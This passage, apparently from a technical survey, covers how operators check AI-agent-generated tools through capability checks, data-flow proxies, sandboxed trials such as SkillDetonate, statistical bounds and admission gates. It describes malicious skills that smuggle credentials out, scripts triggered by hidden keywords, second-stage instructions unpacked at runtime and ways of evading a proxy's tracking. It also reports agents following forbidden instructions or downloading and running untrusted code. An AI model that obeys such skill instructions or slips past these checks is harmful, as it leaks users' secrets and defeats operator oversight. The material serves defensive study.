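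A check that works from lists of abilities can avoid most of this. Adding an ability never removes anything from the closure, so if one calculation shows that all 50 tools together are safe, every smaller group is safe too. Spera gives a standard algorithm that runs in time proportional to *n* + *mk*, where *n* is the number of abilities, *m* is the number of rules, and *k* is the largest number of abilities that any rule requires. The calculation can't find a danger that the lists and rules leave out.

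Wang and colleagues propose a simple combination check for new skills. It pools the abilities of everything installed, adds those of the new skill, and looks for forbidden combinations that the library didn't have before. It blocks the skill if a new combination is critical and warns the user about less serious ones. With all 1,520 skills, the check took less than a millisecond.

However, once a library contains one file reader and one network tool, it already has the forbidden combination, so this check admits every later network tool without a warning. A second mode reports risky pairs individually and would list the new tool, but judging by the audit of ClawHub, most of its warnings would be false alarms.

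A bigger problem is that most useful libraries will fail a check of the whole set. Many ordinary tasks involve both reading files and using the network, so refusing every library that can do both would block a lot of legitimate work. The operator can instead give each task only some of the tools, or use a finer check that distinguishes harmful combinations from harmless ones.

### Computing what an agent can reach

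A finer check can follow the paths through the code. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, did this for a trading application whose AI component must never place an order by itself. The developer lists the dangerous functions and specifies which of them each entry point, such as the chat window, may reach. A checker then works out which functions call which, and fails any entry point with a path to a dangerous function it isn't allowed to reach.

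Takashita planted eight holes in a copy of the application. In one, the chat component reached the order function through a helper it already used. In another, it called the function under a different name. The checker found all eight, while the application's existing test, which searched one file for forbidden names, found two.

The first version of the rules also rejected legitimate behaviour. Four of the five entry points failed because the AI component saved its harmless activity log with the same function that could change the record of a practice trading account. Takashita fixed this by treating writes to the two files as different abilities. An operator can do the same for generated tools by replacing the ability "can write files" with "can write to the reports folder".

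The checker can also miss paths. On a second application, it initially found only three of the eleven entry points that reached dangerous functions, because it didn't follow one of the ways that program passed messages. Takashita fixed this, but both programs were the author's own, and there is no measurement of how often the checker would reject legitimate changes by other developers.

A general shell makes this kind of analysis much less informative. Takashita asked a commercial coding agent to list the tools available to it in one session and sort them by ten kinds of effect. The agent listed 143 tools. Takashita then considered what would happen if an operator removed every tool that could produce a given effect, except the shell. The shell could still produce five of the ten effects: writing files, starting programs, using the network, changing the code repository and reading secrets.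 The other five, such as publishing something or contacting a person, required login details that the shell didn't have.

This is one session, and the agent classified its own tools from their descriptions. But the same reasoning applies to any agent with an unrestricted shell, including the terminal-based agents described earlier. For such an agent, the closure contains everything the shell's permissions allow, whichever other tools the operator has approved. Refusing a generated tool that deletes files achieves little if the agent can run the deletion command itself. To shrink the closure, the operator has to restrict the shell's access to files, networks and login details.

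### Following the data

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the agent keep all its tools and attaches the restrictions to the data. Three of the researchers also worked on SkillReact. Suppose an agent reads a salary spreadsheet that it may show to the user but not email to anyone. It combines the salaries with public news in a summary and then tries to email the summary. Each tool is working as intended, but the email would disclose the salaries.

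ChainCaps gives every piece of data a list of the places it may still go. When a tool *t* turns inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the output's list is

*B*(*y*) = *P*(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)

Here *B*(*x*) is the set of destinations allowed for *x*, *P*(*t*) is the largest set that the tool allows for its output, and ∩ keeps only the destinations that appear in every set. Data can therefore lose permissions as it passes through tools but never gain them. The news may go anywhere and the spreadsheet may only go to the user's screen, so the summary may only go to the screen. A proxy, which is a program between the agent and its tools, checks the data's allowed destinations before any tool sends or writes it. If the operator wants to release the summary, a signed token can authorise that one use.

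Jiang and colleagues prove that, without such a token, data can go only to destinations that all of its sources allow. The proof assumes that the operator described the sources and tools correctly and that the proxy sees every relevant movement of data.

The proxy can't determine which parts of the model's context influenced its next output, so ChainCaps assumes that all of them did. After the agent reads the salary spreadsheet, the proxy may therefore block an unrelated email. It wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult but legitimate scenarios. Clearing the restrictions on the context between tasks reduced this to 20%, but stored tools that keep data from earlier tasks could then bring restricted data back without its restrictions.

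In the main evaluation, with five models and 82 tasks, ChainCaps interfered much less with legitimate tasks. The models completed 96% to 100% of them with ChainCaps in place. Attacks succeeded in 25% to 68% of runs without ChainCaps, depending on the model, and in 0% to 4.8% with it.

These results depend heavily on the tool descriptions, which Jiang and colleagues call manifests. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate task when experts wrote the manifests. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3% of attacks, and half of the legitimate tasks failed. This is a serious concern for generated tools, because the agent that writes a tool usually writes its description too.

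Most of the attacks that still succeeded used scripts or shell commands to move data where the proxy couldn't track it. Generated tools are often scripts. If one reads a file and emails the contents, the proxy detects a single call, and only an accurate manifest would show that the call does both. An operator could reduce this problem by making generated tools call the existing file and email tools through the proxy instead of reading files and sending email directly.

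ChainCaps also protects only against combinations that send data where it isn't allowed to go. Suppose one tool lists temporary files and another deletes everything on the list. If the list is wrong, the second tool deletes the wrong files, even though the data went only where it was allowed.

### Rules about the order of calls

An operator can also write rules about sequences of calls. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a system that collects facts about each tool from its description, its source code, and records of its test runs, then applies rules written in a logic language. One rule might block any tool that can both run shell commands and use the network. Other rules depend on the task and on what has already happened. For example, an agent may use the network to look up the weather, but not after it has read sensitive files.

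Such rules can allow work that a check of the whole set of tools would refuse. For example, an agent could download public salary figures and then open the company's own spreadsheet, because it sends nothing off the machine after opening the file. But someone has to anticipate the dangerous sequence. The rules also depend on accurate facts about the tools, so a tool that behaves differently in test runs than in real use may get past them.

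Ravindran and Deochake tested the system on 20 scenarios, including single calls and longer workflows, and it judged all of them correctly. Two alternatives that used the same facts, one with ordinary hand-written checks and one with a language model, also got every scenario right, so the choice of logic language did not affect accuracy in this test. Removing the rules about combinations and about mismatches between declared and observed effects made the results substantially worse. But the sample is small, and a system with a 10% error rate would still get all 20 right about 12% of the time.

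A separate test of tool admission gives some idea of how much useful work such checks refuse. It used 16 tools, half of them malicious. The logic rules were most accurate, at 88%, when they used tool descriptions, traces of each tool's requests to the operating system, and effects observed in mock runs. Adding source code analysis revealed more dangerous behaviour, but also led the system to refuse more of the harmless tools that had powerful abilities.

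## Running a candidate in isolation to find its effects

Reading a tool's code does not show what input it will receive, what state it will start from or how outside services will reply. In a trial execution, the operator supplies all three by running the candidate in isolation with copies of real files and simulated services, and records what it does.

A trial has the opposite weakness to an over-approximating checker. Let *O* be the set of effects that a tool *p* had in its trials. As before, *E*(*p*) is the set of effects it could have on some run, and *Ê*(*p*) is the larger set that a sound checker computes. Then

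*O* ⊆ *E*(*p*) ⊆ *Ê*(*p*)

The checker lists effects that the tool doesn't have, while the trial misses some that it does. If *O* contains an effect that the tool's description doesn't mention, the description is wrong. Even if everything in *O* matches the description, the tool may do something else under untested conditions. This assumes that the trial conditions could arise in real use, because an unrealistic trial can produce effects that would never happen otherwise.

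### Setting up the trial

The operator starts by copying the files, database rows and settings that the tool will work on. The copy needs the same links as the original, including any junctions like those in the September 2026 accident, but each link should point to a copy of its target. If the junctions in a trial of that script had pointed to the live project, the trial would have deleted the project, so a trial should have no access to the originals.

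Containers are a common way to cut off that access. *MUSE-Autoskill* gives each skill run its own container and file system, so side effects stay inside the container. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write one program to combine several tools. For production use, it recommends network controls, fewer privileges, and stronger isolation than a basic separate environment.

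Next, the operator replaces real passwords and login keys with fake ones. A tool that finds no key may stop at once and appear harmless. If a fake key appears in an outgoing message, it also shows that the tool disclosed it. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) describes an earlier study that used fake keys this way to run 4,287 skills, chosen from 98,380 because a static check found them suspicious. *Beyond Maliciousness* ran every skill in its sample, whether or not a scanner would have flagged it. An operator should probably do the same with generated tools, because running only the suspicious ones can't reveal what the reviewers missed.

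An isolated run needs stand-ins for outside services, which are programs that accept the same requests but don't act on them. In *Runtime Skill Audit*, Lan and Xiao replaced a Gmail command with a fake one that recorded how each skill tried to use it.

The operator then runs the tool with different inputs, starting states and replies. Lan and Xiao had a language model read each skill and list the files, memory and services it might touch. For each risk, the model wrote a plausible user request and specified the files that had to exist beforehand. In one of their examples, a skill organises files and quietly sends any .json files away for "review". This does little harm in most folders, but a great deal in one that contains auth.json, which holds login details.

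A run that breaks down early can look like a clean one. Lan and Xiao's system tries to repair and repeat such runs, and it can return a verdict of "uncertain". In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber tested skills whose instructions included an action that many operators forbid, such as downloading a program and running it at once. The agent attempted such an action with 4 of 54 skills in an early experiment and 23 of 53 in a later one. They think the main reason for the difference is that the later setup executed the permitted commands. In a pilot run that didn't execute them, the agent used up its turns checking whether its tools worked and never reached the installation step. They had changed other things too, so the cause isn't certain.

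### Recording the effects and comparing them with the description

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) describes a scanner that collects four kinds of evidence during a trial: the agent's actions (including blocked ones), system calls and processes, network traffic, and file changes. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, such as to open a file or connect to another machine. Programs normally can't write to the disk or send a message without one, so the record of system calls doesn't depend on what the tool prints about itself. *SkillAudit* (2026) also logs changes to file permissions and replies from outside networks.

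After the run, the operator compares the files, databases and accounts with their earlier state. The comparison should cover everything the tool could have changed, not only its target. *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (2026) examined attacks on an agent in a simulated bank. With the baseline agent, the attacker achieved its goal in 201 runs, but the final account states showed unauthorised changes in 236. Checking only whether the attacker achieved its goal would miss, for example, money sent to the wrong recipient. Similarly, the September clean-up script would have passed a test that checked only whether it removed the old mirror.

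But comparing states can miss disclosures, because a disclosure may leave the data unchanged. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) compared automated judges given only the record of an agent's actions with judges given only the changed environment, and found that they failed on different cases. Giving one judge both kinds of evidence did not solve this, because a judge that had the record stopped inspecting the environment. It is better to run the two checks separately and investigate if either finds a problem.

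Finally, the operator compares the observed effects with the declared ones. The idea predates language-model agents. *Beyond Maliciousness* cites SkillExplorer, which in 2020 ran 30,801 skills for voice assistants and compared the data they asked users for with their stated policies. For agent skills, Taneja and Weber found that 50 of 144 executed commands had a type of consequence that appeared in none of the code in the skill's document. All 50 fell into their general category for shell commands rather than a more dangerous one, so a mismatch is often a reason to look closer but not yet to refuse the candidate.

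The comparison also needs a precise description. Deleting the live project would be consistent with "Cleans up old files" but would violate "Deletes files inside the folder named by the caller, and nothing that a link leads to."

### SkillDetonate

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026, mainly at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology) describes one of the most detailed trial systems so far, SkillDetonate, which is designed to detect malicious skills. It gives a skill to an ordinary coding agent in a container, lets the agent follow it, and judges the result from file access and system calls, ignoring the agent's own opinion of the skill.

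Some skills create new instructions while they run. For example, a script in the skill might unpack a second document that tells the agent what to do next. A trial of only the original instructions would never reach that document. SkillDetonate therefore treats every file that the skill creates in its own folder as part of the skill. When a new file looks like written instructions, for example because its name ends in .md, the system gives it to the agent in the same session, and the agent follows it as if it had come with the skill.

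The system also tracks sensitive data. A layer between the container and its files handles every attempt to open a file. If the file belongs to the skill, the layer returns the real contents. If the file is on a list of sensitive files, such as login keys, the layer returns a label like "#data1" without reading the real secret. For any other file, it reports that the file doesn't exist.

Suppose a script reads a login key, compresses it and saves the result, and a second program uploads that file. Searching the upload for "#data1" would fail because compression has changed the text, so SkillDetonate follows the chain of programs and files. Every file the script writes after reading the labelled data counts as sensitive, and so does the upload, because the second program read one of those files. If the data passes through the language model instead, the model receives only the label, and any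 later command that contains the label must have got it from the original read.

Two rules determine the verdict from these records. Sensitive data must not reach an outside address that the operator hasn't approved. And once the agent has read the skill, it may write only to approved folders and may not install or run programs from untrusted sources.

Ji and colleagues tested the system on 150 skills with injected malicious instructions, each in its original form and two disguised forms. It detected 96.7% of them. It also flagged three of 150 harmless samples (2%), but these were 50 skills in three forms each, so the false-positive rate is quite uncertain. On 622 malicious skills that people had published, it detected 87.3% across the same three forms. The researchers had excluded another 81 from the original collection of 703 because they couldn't reproduce the harm in a single Linux container.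 If all 81 counted as misses, the rate would be about 77%.

They also switched off each main feature in turn. Without data tracking, detection on the injected skills hardly changed, but false positives rose from 2% to 16% because the system could no longer tell a skill that only used a sensitive file from one that sent the file's contents away. Without the feature that follows new instructions, detection of skills that unpacked their instructions during the run fell from 95.3% to 30%.

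Most of the misses among the published skills happened because the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't carry it out. Other skills needed a live server, a key or an account that the trial didn't provide, and a few ran past the 15-minute limit. An agent's failure to follow instructions matters less for a generated script, because the operator can run the script directly. But a script can contain branches that run only under certain conditions, which the trial has to create.

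An operator would need to make other changes to SkillDetonate to test generated tools. If the system hid every ordinary file, a clean-up script would have almost nothing to clean up. SkillDetonate also lets network traffic leave the container directly, which is reasonable when the only secrets inside are labels, but a tool that places orders would place real orders. The rule about approved folders is probably the most useful part to keep, since it applies to mistakes as much as to theft. Ji and colleagues measured only detection of malicious skills, so nobody knows how many accidental faults the system would catch.

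### What trials miss

In one of Lan and Xiao's examples, a skill that appears to tidy up reports contains a script that searches the text for words such as "continuity" or "archive". If it finds one, it prepares to send the agent's login file to an outside server. A trial could run the script on hundreds of ordinary reports without triggering this. In their trial, the agent found the problem by reading the script and refused to run it. Their system detected 44 of 50 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 4 of 50 harmless ones, and they acknowledge that untested inputs can still hide harm.

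Other effects appear only after repeated runs have built up state. For example, a generated backup tool might save a copy of a folder on each run and delete the oldest copy once there are more than ten. If every trial starts with an empty backup folder, the tool never deletes anything. Eleven runs without emptying the backup folder would trigger a deletion, and if someone has also stored their own copy in that folder, the tool may delete that one first.

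*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that safety arguments about a single task fail once stored information can influence later tasks. A harmful entry in an agent's memory can go unused until long after the session that created it. *SkillHarm* (2026), a set of 879 attacks built on 71 skills, includes attacks whose effects appear only if the skill's files carry over from one task to the next.

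The operator can deal with this in two ways. One is to run the tool repeatedly without resetting the state, and compare the state after each run. This would find the fault in the backup tool, but it can be slow. The other, which Lan and Xiao use, is to create the stored memories and files before the run. This is faster but only works if someone guesses correctly which state matters. Lan and Xiao note that their audit can miss interactions over long periods.

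An isolated trial can miss effects that a tool would have in real use, and it can produce effects that wouldn't occur there. A fake payment service that always replies won't reveal that a tool pays twice when a reply gets lost. The operator can test for this by making the stand-in accept a payment and then drop the connection, but only if they think of that failure first. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a benchmark that replaces dangerous services with stand-ins, states that it doesn't measure whether real harm would have occurred. In one of Taneja and Weber's runs, the agent tried to install a program with Homebrew, an installer common on Macs. That failed in the Linux container, so the agent downloaded and ran code from the internet instead, which it might never have done on a developer's Mac.

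Some effects occur after the trial has ended. *OpenSkillRisk* includes skills that leave behind scheduled tasks, startup programs or background services, which keep acting after the agent's task ends. The comparison of states should therefore cover these as well as ordinary files, and it helps to leave the container running for a while with its clock set forward. Copied files should also keep their original dates, because a tool that deletes anything older than 30 days will do nothing in a trial if every file has today's date.

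### How much a series of clean runs proves

Suppose that a tool fails with the same probability *q* on every run, and that the runs are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is then (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. To get a 95% upper bound on *q*, find the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *q*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

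The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *q*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *q* is about −*q*. With 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. If the true failure rate were 1%, only about 5% of 300-run series would be clean, and 10,000 uses would produce about 100 failures on average.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
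|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2,589 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 295 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The bound is the highest failure rate that the trials can't rule out at this confidence level, and the true rate may be far lower. Taneja and Weber also estimate the chance that the next run fails after ten clean runs. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, that chance is 1 in 12, or about 8.3%. The same calculation for 300 clean runs gives 1 in 302.

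Taneja and Weber calculate that a failure rate of 0.5% gives a 99.3% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 uses. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a failure does, and should be decided at admission.

*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, uses the same rule to plan its tests. It needs a few hundred runs in each condition to support a claim that damage occurs less than 1% of the time. Running a one-second script 300 times takes five minutes. SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds per skill, so 300 runs would take almost 13 hours.

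The bound also covers only failures that the trial can detect. If the records show half of all failures, 300 apparently clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2%. The runs give no bound on failures that the records can never show, such as those caused by a task scheduled for next month.

### Why different starting states matter more than repetition

In the notation of the first section, a run's effect is *E* = *f*(*c*, *i*, *s*, *r*), where *c* is the code, *i* the input, *s* the state and *r* the outside responses. If all four stay the same, an ordinary script does the same thing each time, and 300 runs reveal no more than one. Repetition helps when something varies between runs, such as the timing of two programs or the choices of a language model that follows a written skill.

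Testing from only a few starting states can be misleading too. Suppose an operator prepares ten starting states and runs the tool 30 times in each. If the starting state alone determines whether the tool fails, the 300 runs amount to a sample of ten. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 25.9% instead of 1%, and even this bound assumes the ten states are a random sample of those in real use.

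Real use can break the independence assumption as well. If a server returns an error page for an hour, every copy of the clean-up script that runs during that hour may delete the wrong files. The average could still be one failure in 100 uses, but the failures would happen together, perhaps before anyone could intervene. A tool's earlier runs can also change the state for later ones, as with the backup tool, and conditions may gradually drift from those in the trial. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical guarantees about agents, warns that these guarantees hold only under assumptions that audits don't test, including the assumption that test results carry over to the new setting.

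Choosing the starting states deliberately can find faults much faster than sampling them at random. Suppose the folder is missing in one of every 1,000 uses of the clean-up script. Random samples of real conditions would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of including this case. An operator who has read the script can remove the folder and find the fault in a single run. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the folder exists and whether the server replies, give 1,024 combinations. If each run takes one second, all of them can be tested in about 17 minutes.

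Runs under deliberately difficult conditions don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how often those conditions occur. It makes sense to do both these runs and random ones, but to calculate the bound on the failure rate only from the random runs. If the tool fails and the agent repairs it, the operator should test the new version under the same conditions. *ANI-Gamut* similarly replays identical faults across the designs it compares, so that a difference in damage is less likely to be due to chance.

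## Deciding whether to keep a tool, and on what terms

After review and trial, the operator can discard a candidate, admit it to the tool library, or admit it with restrictions. Discarding is worth considering first, because the task that prompted the tool is usually finished and someone has to maintain every tool that stays.

### Whether stored tools help

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two benchmarks of office work. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company and has 174 tasks. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. In one setup, the agent had only a Bash shell. In another, it also had a folder that persisted from task to task and a prompt encouraging it to save reusable tools there.

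On TheAgentCompany, Claude Opus 4.8 made 21 tools, used 19 and reused 12 in a later task. GPT-5.5 made 12, used 10 and reused 6. But storing tools did not detectably raise the average score. Compared with Bash alone, the score changed by −1.6 percentage points on TheAgentCompany (95% confidence interval −3.6 to 0.3) and −0.2 points on APEX-Agents (−2.4 to 2.0).

Frequent use doesn't show that a tool is valuable. On APEX-Agents, the agents used one text-extraction script 254 times. Yet on tasks where they used any stored tool, the average score was only 0.1 points higher than with Bash alone, and they processed about 63,000 more tokens per task. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, cites another benchmark in which agents used skills often without much benefit.

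Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, found that whether a tool helps an agent operate websites depends on which model uses it. On one benchmark, tools written by GPT-5-mini raised the success rate of the weaker GPT-5-nano from 24.4% to 28.6%, while the stronger GPT-5's fell from 52.9% to 50.9%. On two of the websites, the researchers also compared tools written by different models. GPT-5-nano improved with every model's tools, but GPT-5-mini improved reliably only with GPT-5's. In another system, many of the most complex tools went unused. Lou and colleagues recommend limiting tools to fixed operations and leaving the planning to the agent.

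These models are now old, but a newer result supports the same conclusion. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial service from their company, Zep, that turns records of successful tasks into skills. A strong model attempted each task first, and weaker models then attempted the same tasks with and without the resulting skills. The skills raised the weaker models' pass rates by 4.5 to 18.8 points. Most of the gain came on tasks that the strong model had solved, and the main benchmarks didn't test new tasks. Zep was also evaluating its own product.

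The evidence for keeping a tool is best when a cheaper model will repeat a job that a stronger one has worked out. If the same model will repeat the job, it can probably do about as well by writing a new script.

There is also a safety argument for keeping some tools. If the operator discards a clean-up script, the agent may write another next month that nobody has reviewed or tried. In the September 2026 accident, the script that deleted the live project was newly written. A stored tool has had more testing, but it may run under conditions that its author never considered. Keeping it is worthwhile if

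*n* × (*t* + (*q*₀ − *q*) × *h*) > *a*

where *n* is the number of future uses, *t* is the time saved per use, *q*₀ is the chance that a newly written script does damage, *q* is the chance that the stored tool does, *h* is the time needed to repair the damage, and *a* is the time spent on review, trials and upkeep.

Suppose the operator expects to use a stored tool 100 times, each use saves one minute over writing a new script, a failure takes 600 minutes to repair, and admission and upkeep take 240 minutes. If the tool and a new script are equally likely to fail, keeping the tool saves only 100 minutes, so the operator should discard it. If trials and repairs reduce the tool's failure rate to 0.5%, compared with 1% for a new script, each use saves another three minutes on average. The total saving is then 400 minutes, which justifies the 240 spent on admission and upkeep. If the tool instead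 fails 2% of the time, each use loses five minutes on average, so more uses increase the loss.

Nobody seems to have measured *q*₀ and *q* for damage, but Mak and colleagues compared how often calls succeeded. On TheAgentCompany, 94.0% of Opus 4.8's calls to reused tools succeeded, compared with 95.3% of its new shell commands. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 83.7% and 88.3%. These tools had passed no admission check, and a call can succeed while deleting the wrong files. Still, the results give no reason to assume that storing a tool makes it more reliable, so any improvement has to come from the checks.

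### What different gates can detect

A gate is a check that a candidate must pass before admission. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* writes this as a constraint: maximize expected reward over skills *s*, subject to *V*(*s*) = 1, where *V* is 1 if the skill passes verification and 0 if it fails. The survey describes this verification as a guarantee against faults such as privilege escalation, but whether it is one depends on the gate. A unit test, one of the survey's examples, covers only the cases that someone wrote.

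Among the systems the two surveys compare, some use unit tests, some ask a language model to judge the candidate, and some have no check. ContractSkill, which Li includes, attaches conditions that must hold before and after a skill runs and that ordinary code can check. The surveys don't always agree on what a system does. For SkillOpt, one lists unit tests and a model judge, while Li lists performance on tasks held back from training, so an operator should find out which checks a gate actually runs.

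Neither survey's comparison gives the costs of each gate or the faults it misses, but the general strengths and weaknesses are fairly clear.

| Gate | What it can detect | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Wrong results, and unwanted effects if the test compares the whole state | Writing cases and the results to expect | Conditions that no case includes |
| Model judge | Missing safeguards, or code that doesn't fit the tool's purpose | One or more model calls per candidate | Facts about the files and services, and mistakes it shares with the author |
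| Formal contract | Any breach of the written conditions, if a sound checker proves them | Writing the contract, and losing safe tools that the checker can't prove | Anything the contract leaves out |
| Regression check | A new version that does worse than the old one | Storing old cases and running both versions | Faults in both versions |
| Human review | A tool that nobody needs, or a risk that the owner wouldn't accept | Delay and attention | Details in long code, and conditions the reviewer doesn't know about |

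A useful contract for the clean-up script would require the folder to exist, the list of files to keep to contain at least one name, and everything outside the folder to be unchanged afterwards. A test can check the last condition in the cases it runs, while a proof would cover every case within its assumptions. Neither would detect a list that names the wrong files.

Tests and model judges are less useful if they repeat the assumptions of the agent that wrote the tool. An agent that has never considered links that lead out of a folder is unlikely to write a test for them. In Zep, one model proposes a skill and another judges whether the evidence supports each claim in it. Chalef and colleagues argue that checking a claim is a narrower task than writing a procedure. Both are language models and may make the same mistakes, so ordinary code also checks that each citation matches a recorded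 event.

A regression check is necessary even when a tool's author calls a change minor. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) cites research on software libraries that found breaking changes in about a third of releases, despite version labels meant to warn of them.

Human review is best for deciding what risk is acceptable, and a person must give the approval. In Zep, a program's access key can't be used to approve a skill, so an agent with such a key can't use it to approve its own work.

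### Producing a capability and admitting it

Qin and colleagues studied robots whose skills are replaceable software modules. They separate producing a candidate version, through training or programming, from deciding whether to admit it for use on the robot. The decision depends on the candidate, the current version, the rules in force and where the robot will work. The possible outcomes are to reject the candidate, test it in isolation, run it in shadow mode, activate it, or activate it only with extra supervision or a rollback ready. In shadow mode, the candidate receives the same live inputs as the current version but doesn't control the robot.

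There are four checks:

- The interface check asks whether the rest of the system can still call the module correctly.
- The policy check asks whether the existing rules cover everything the module may do.
- The behaviour check compares success, timing, retries, rule violations and other anomalies with those of the current version.
- The recovery check asks whether the system can still stop the module safely or return to the old version.

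In one example, a new grasping module succeeds more often but grips 40% harder and skips a check of the object's alignment. Each grasp stays within the force limit, so a rule applied to single actions doesn't flag it. The behaviour check detects anomalies in 18% of runs, up from 5%. The recovery check shows that the rollback procedure depended on the alignment check.

Qin and colleagues tested the system on a simulated robot arm with 18 good candidates and 24 in which they had planted faults. The first screening accepted all 18 good candidates and blocked 18 of the 24 faulty ones. Later stages caught the other six, which had small faults that stayed just inside the thresholds. For instance, one kind of fault raised the anomaly rate by 0.04, when the limit was 0.05.

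Another experiment ran six rounds of upgrades 15 times. When the robot adopted every new version immediately, the rate of unsafe activation reached 60% in the final round, compared with 0% under the full process. In a separate comparison of the testing stages, shadow mode accounted for 40% of detections, including every case of unstable retries. Qin and colleagues calculated from records of the full process that interface and policy checks alone would have caught half of the faulty candidates, but they did not run this reduced version.

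The safety gain came with some loss of performance. The robot completed 65.5% of tasks with its original modules, 72.9% when it adopted every upgrade, and 67.4% with the full process. On these averages, the process kept only about a quarter of the benefit of upgrading, although Qin and colleagues say it preserves most of it. The results varied a lot between runs, so the true share is uncertain. The planted faults also closely matched the four checks, and nobody has tested the system on a physical robot.

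Most of this applies to generated tools, with two adjustments. A new tool has no earlier version, so the behaviour check has to compare it with how the agent did the job before. A tool in shadow mode also must not have real effects. For example, a clean-up script could list the files it would delete, and the operator could compare that list with what people actually removed.

### Why the setting affects the decision

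Qin and colleagues apply different limits in simulation, on a real robot, and in a space shared with people. They allow fewer anomalies on the real robot and require approval for risky actions in the shared space. A grasping module that sometimes swings too far may be acceptable in a simulator, where a collision harms nobody, but unacceptable beside a person, whom it could injure.

The system tested the same candidates in all three settings and rejected every faulty one in each. One measure rose from 54.4% in the simulation setting to 58.9% in the real-robot setting and 64.4% in the setting near people. It is labelled the false acceptance rate, which can't be right if the system caught every faulty candidate. It is probably the share of good candidates that the system rejected, because the accompanying text says stricter settings reject more candidates. If so, the limits rejected more than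 half of the good candidates even in the simulation setting. All three settings were simulated, so the comparison shows how the rules respond but gives no evidence about injuries.

A decision to keep a generated tool should therefore specify where it may run. A clean-up script that sometimes deletes too much could be useful in a temporary container but unacceptable on a shared drive. In the formula above, moving the script to the container reduces *h*, the harm caused by a failure, even if the failure rate stays the same.

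### Provisional tools and related changes

Zep doesn't treat all admitted skills as equally reliable. It gives each one a maturity tier:

| Tier | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Provisional | One successful attempt at the task |
| Corroborated | Successful attempts in two or more separate cases |
| Established | A success rate in later use that is high enough, after allowing for the number of uses |

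A failed attempt and its successful retry count as one case. The agent's own report of success doesn't count as evidence, so a tool, an authorised person or an outside system has to verify the result.

For the highest tier, Zep uses the lower end of a 95% Wilson confidence interval for the success rate, which prevents a skill from becoming established after a few lucky uses. A skill that succeeds in all *n* of its uses gets a lower bound of about *n*/(*n* + 3.84), which is 57% for five uses, 72% for ten and 93% for 50. A skill with 19 successes in 20 uses gets 76%, so it ranks above one with a perfect record in ten.

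The tier depends on what the verifier counts as success, so an operator who uses tiers for generated tools should count an undeclared effect as a failure, even if the task succeeded.

Zep doesn't run candidate skills itself, because that would require an isolated environment and the login details for each customer's tools. A customer can require tests, run them in its own environment and send Zep the results. By default, Zep admits any candidate that passes its automatic checks, so the next task can use it. Customers can instead require a person's approval for every skill, or only for skills that use particular tools. The second option suits a library in which most tools are harmless but a few can delete files or spend money.

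Zep also groups related changes and admits either all of them or none. Suppose an agent changes the clean-up script to take the list of files to keep as its first input and the folder as its second. It also updates a backup tool that calls the script. If the operator admits only the first change, the backup tool will pass the folder where the script expects the list, so the operator needs to test the two changes together and make a single decision about them.

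### Declaring what a tool does

Assigning a tool to a class is one way to make its declaration precise. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) presents EffectWorld, a simulated office and online shop in which every tool belongs to one of four classes.

| Class | What the tool does | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its inputs alone | Estimating a delivery date | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
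| Read | Looks at stored information without changing it | Listing emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Moving a calendar event | Read the current state first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Deleting an event, sending an email, paying for an order | Propose it and wait for the user's confirmation |

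The last two classes differ in their consequences, not in how the tool works. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipient may have read it.

Each tool also declares whether it is idempotent, meaning that calling it twice with the same inputs leaves the same state as calling it once. Cancelling an order is idempotent, but placing one isn't. When the reply to a call is lost, an agent can safely repeat the call only if the tool is idempotent. The tool also lists the resources it reads and writes, such as one calendar event. If the event isn't known in advance, the list includes all events.

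With these declarations, a program can check a recorded task without asking a model to judge it. The program looks for destructive calls without confirmation, repeated writes that aren't idempotent, and changes the agent made without first reading the current state. This works in EffectWorld because the researchers wrote both the tools and the declarations. For a generated tool, the operator should base the class on the worst effect found in review or trial, even if the agent declared a milder one.

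The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has similar labels. A server can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, idempotent or open-world, which means that the tool deals with outside systems. Kovalenko and Redchych note that the specification treats these labels as advisory. A client can use them to decide when to ask for confirmation, but shouldn't allow a call just because it is labelled "read-only", since a mistaken or malicious server could attach that label to a tool that deletes files. Kovalenko and Redchych also cite a census of 98,291 tools, which found that many carry such labels but that the labels are too coarse to describe what a call does.

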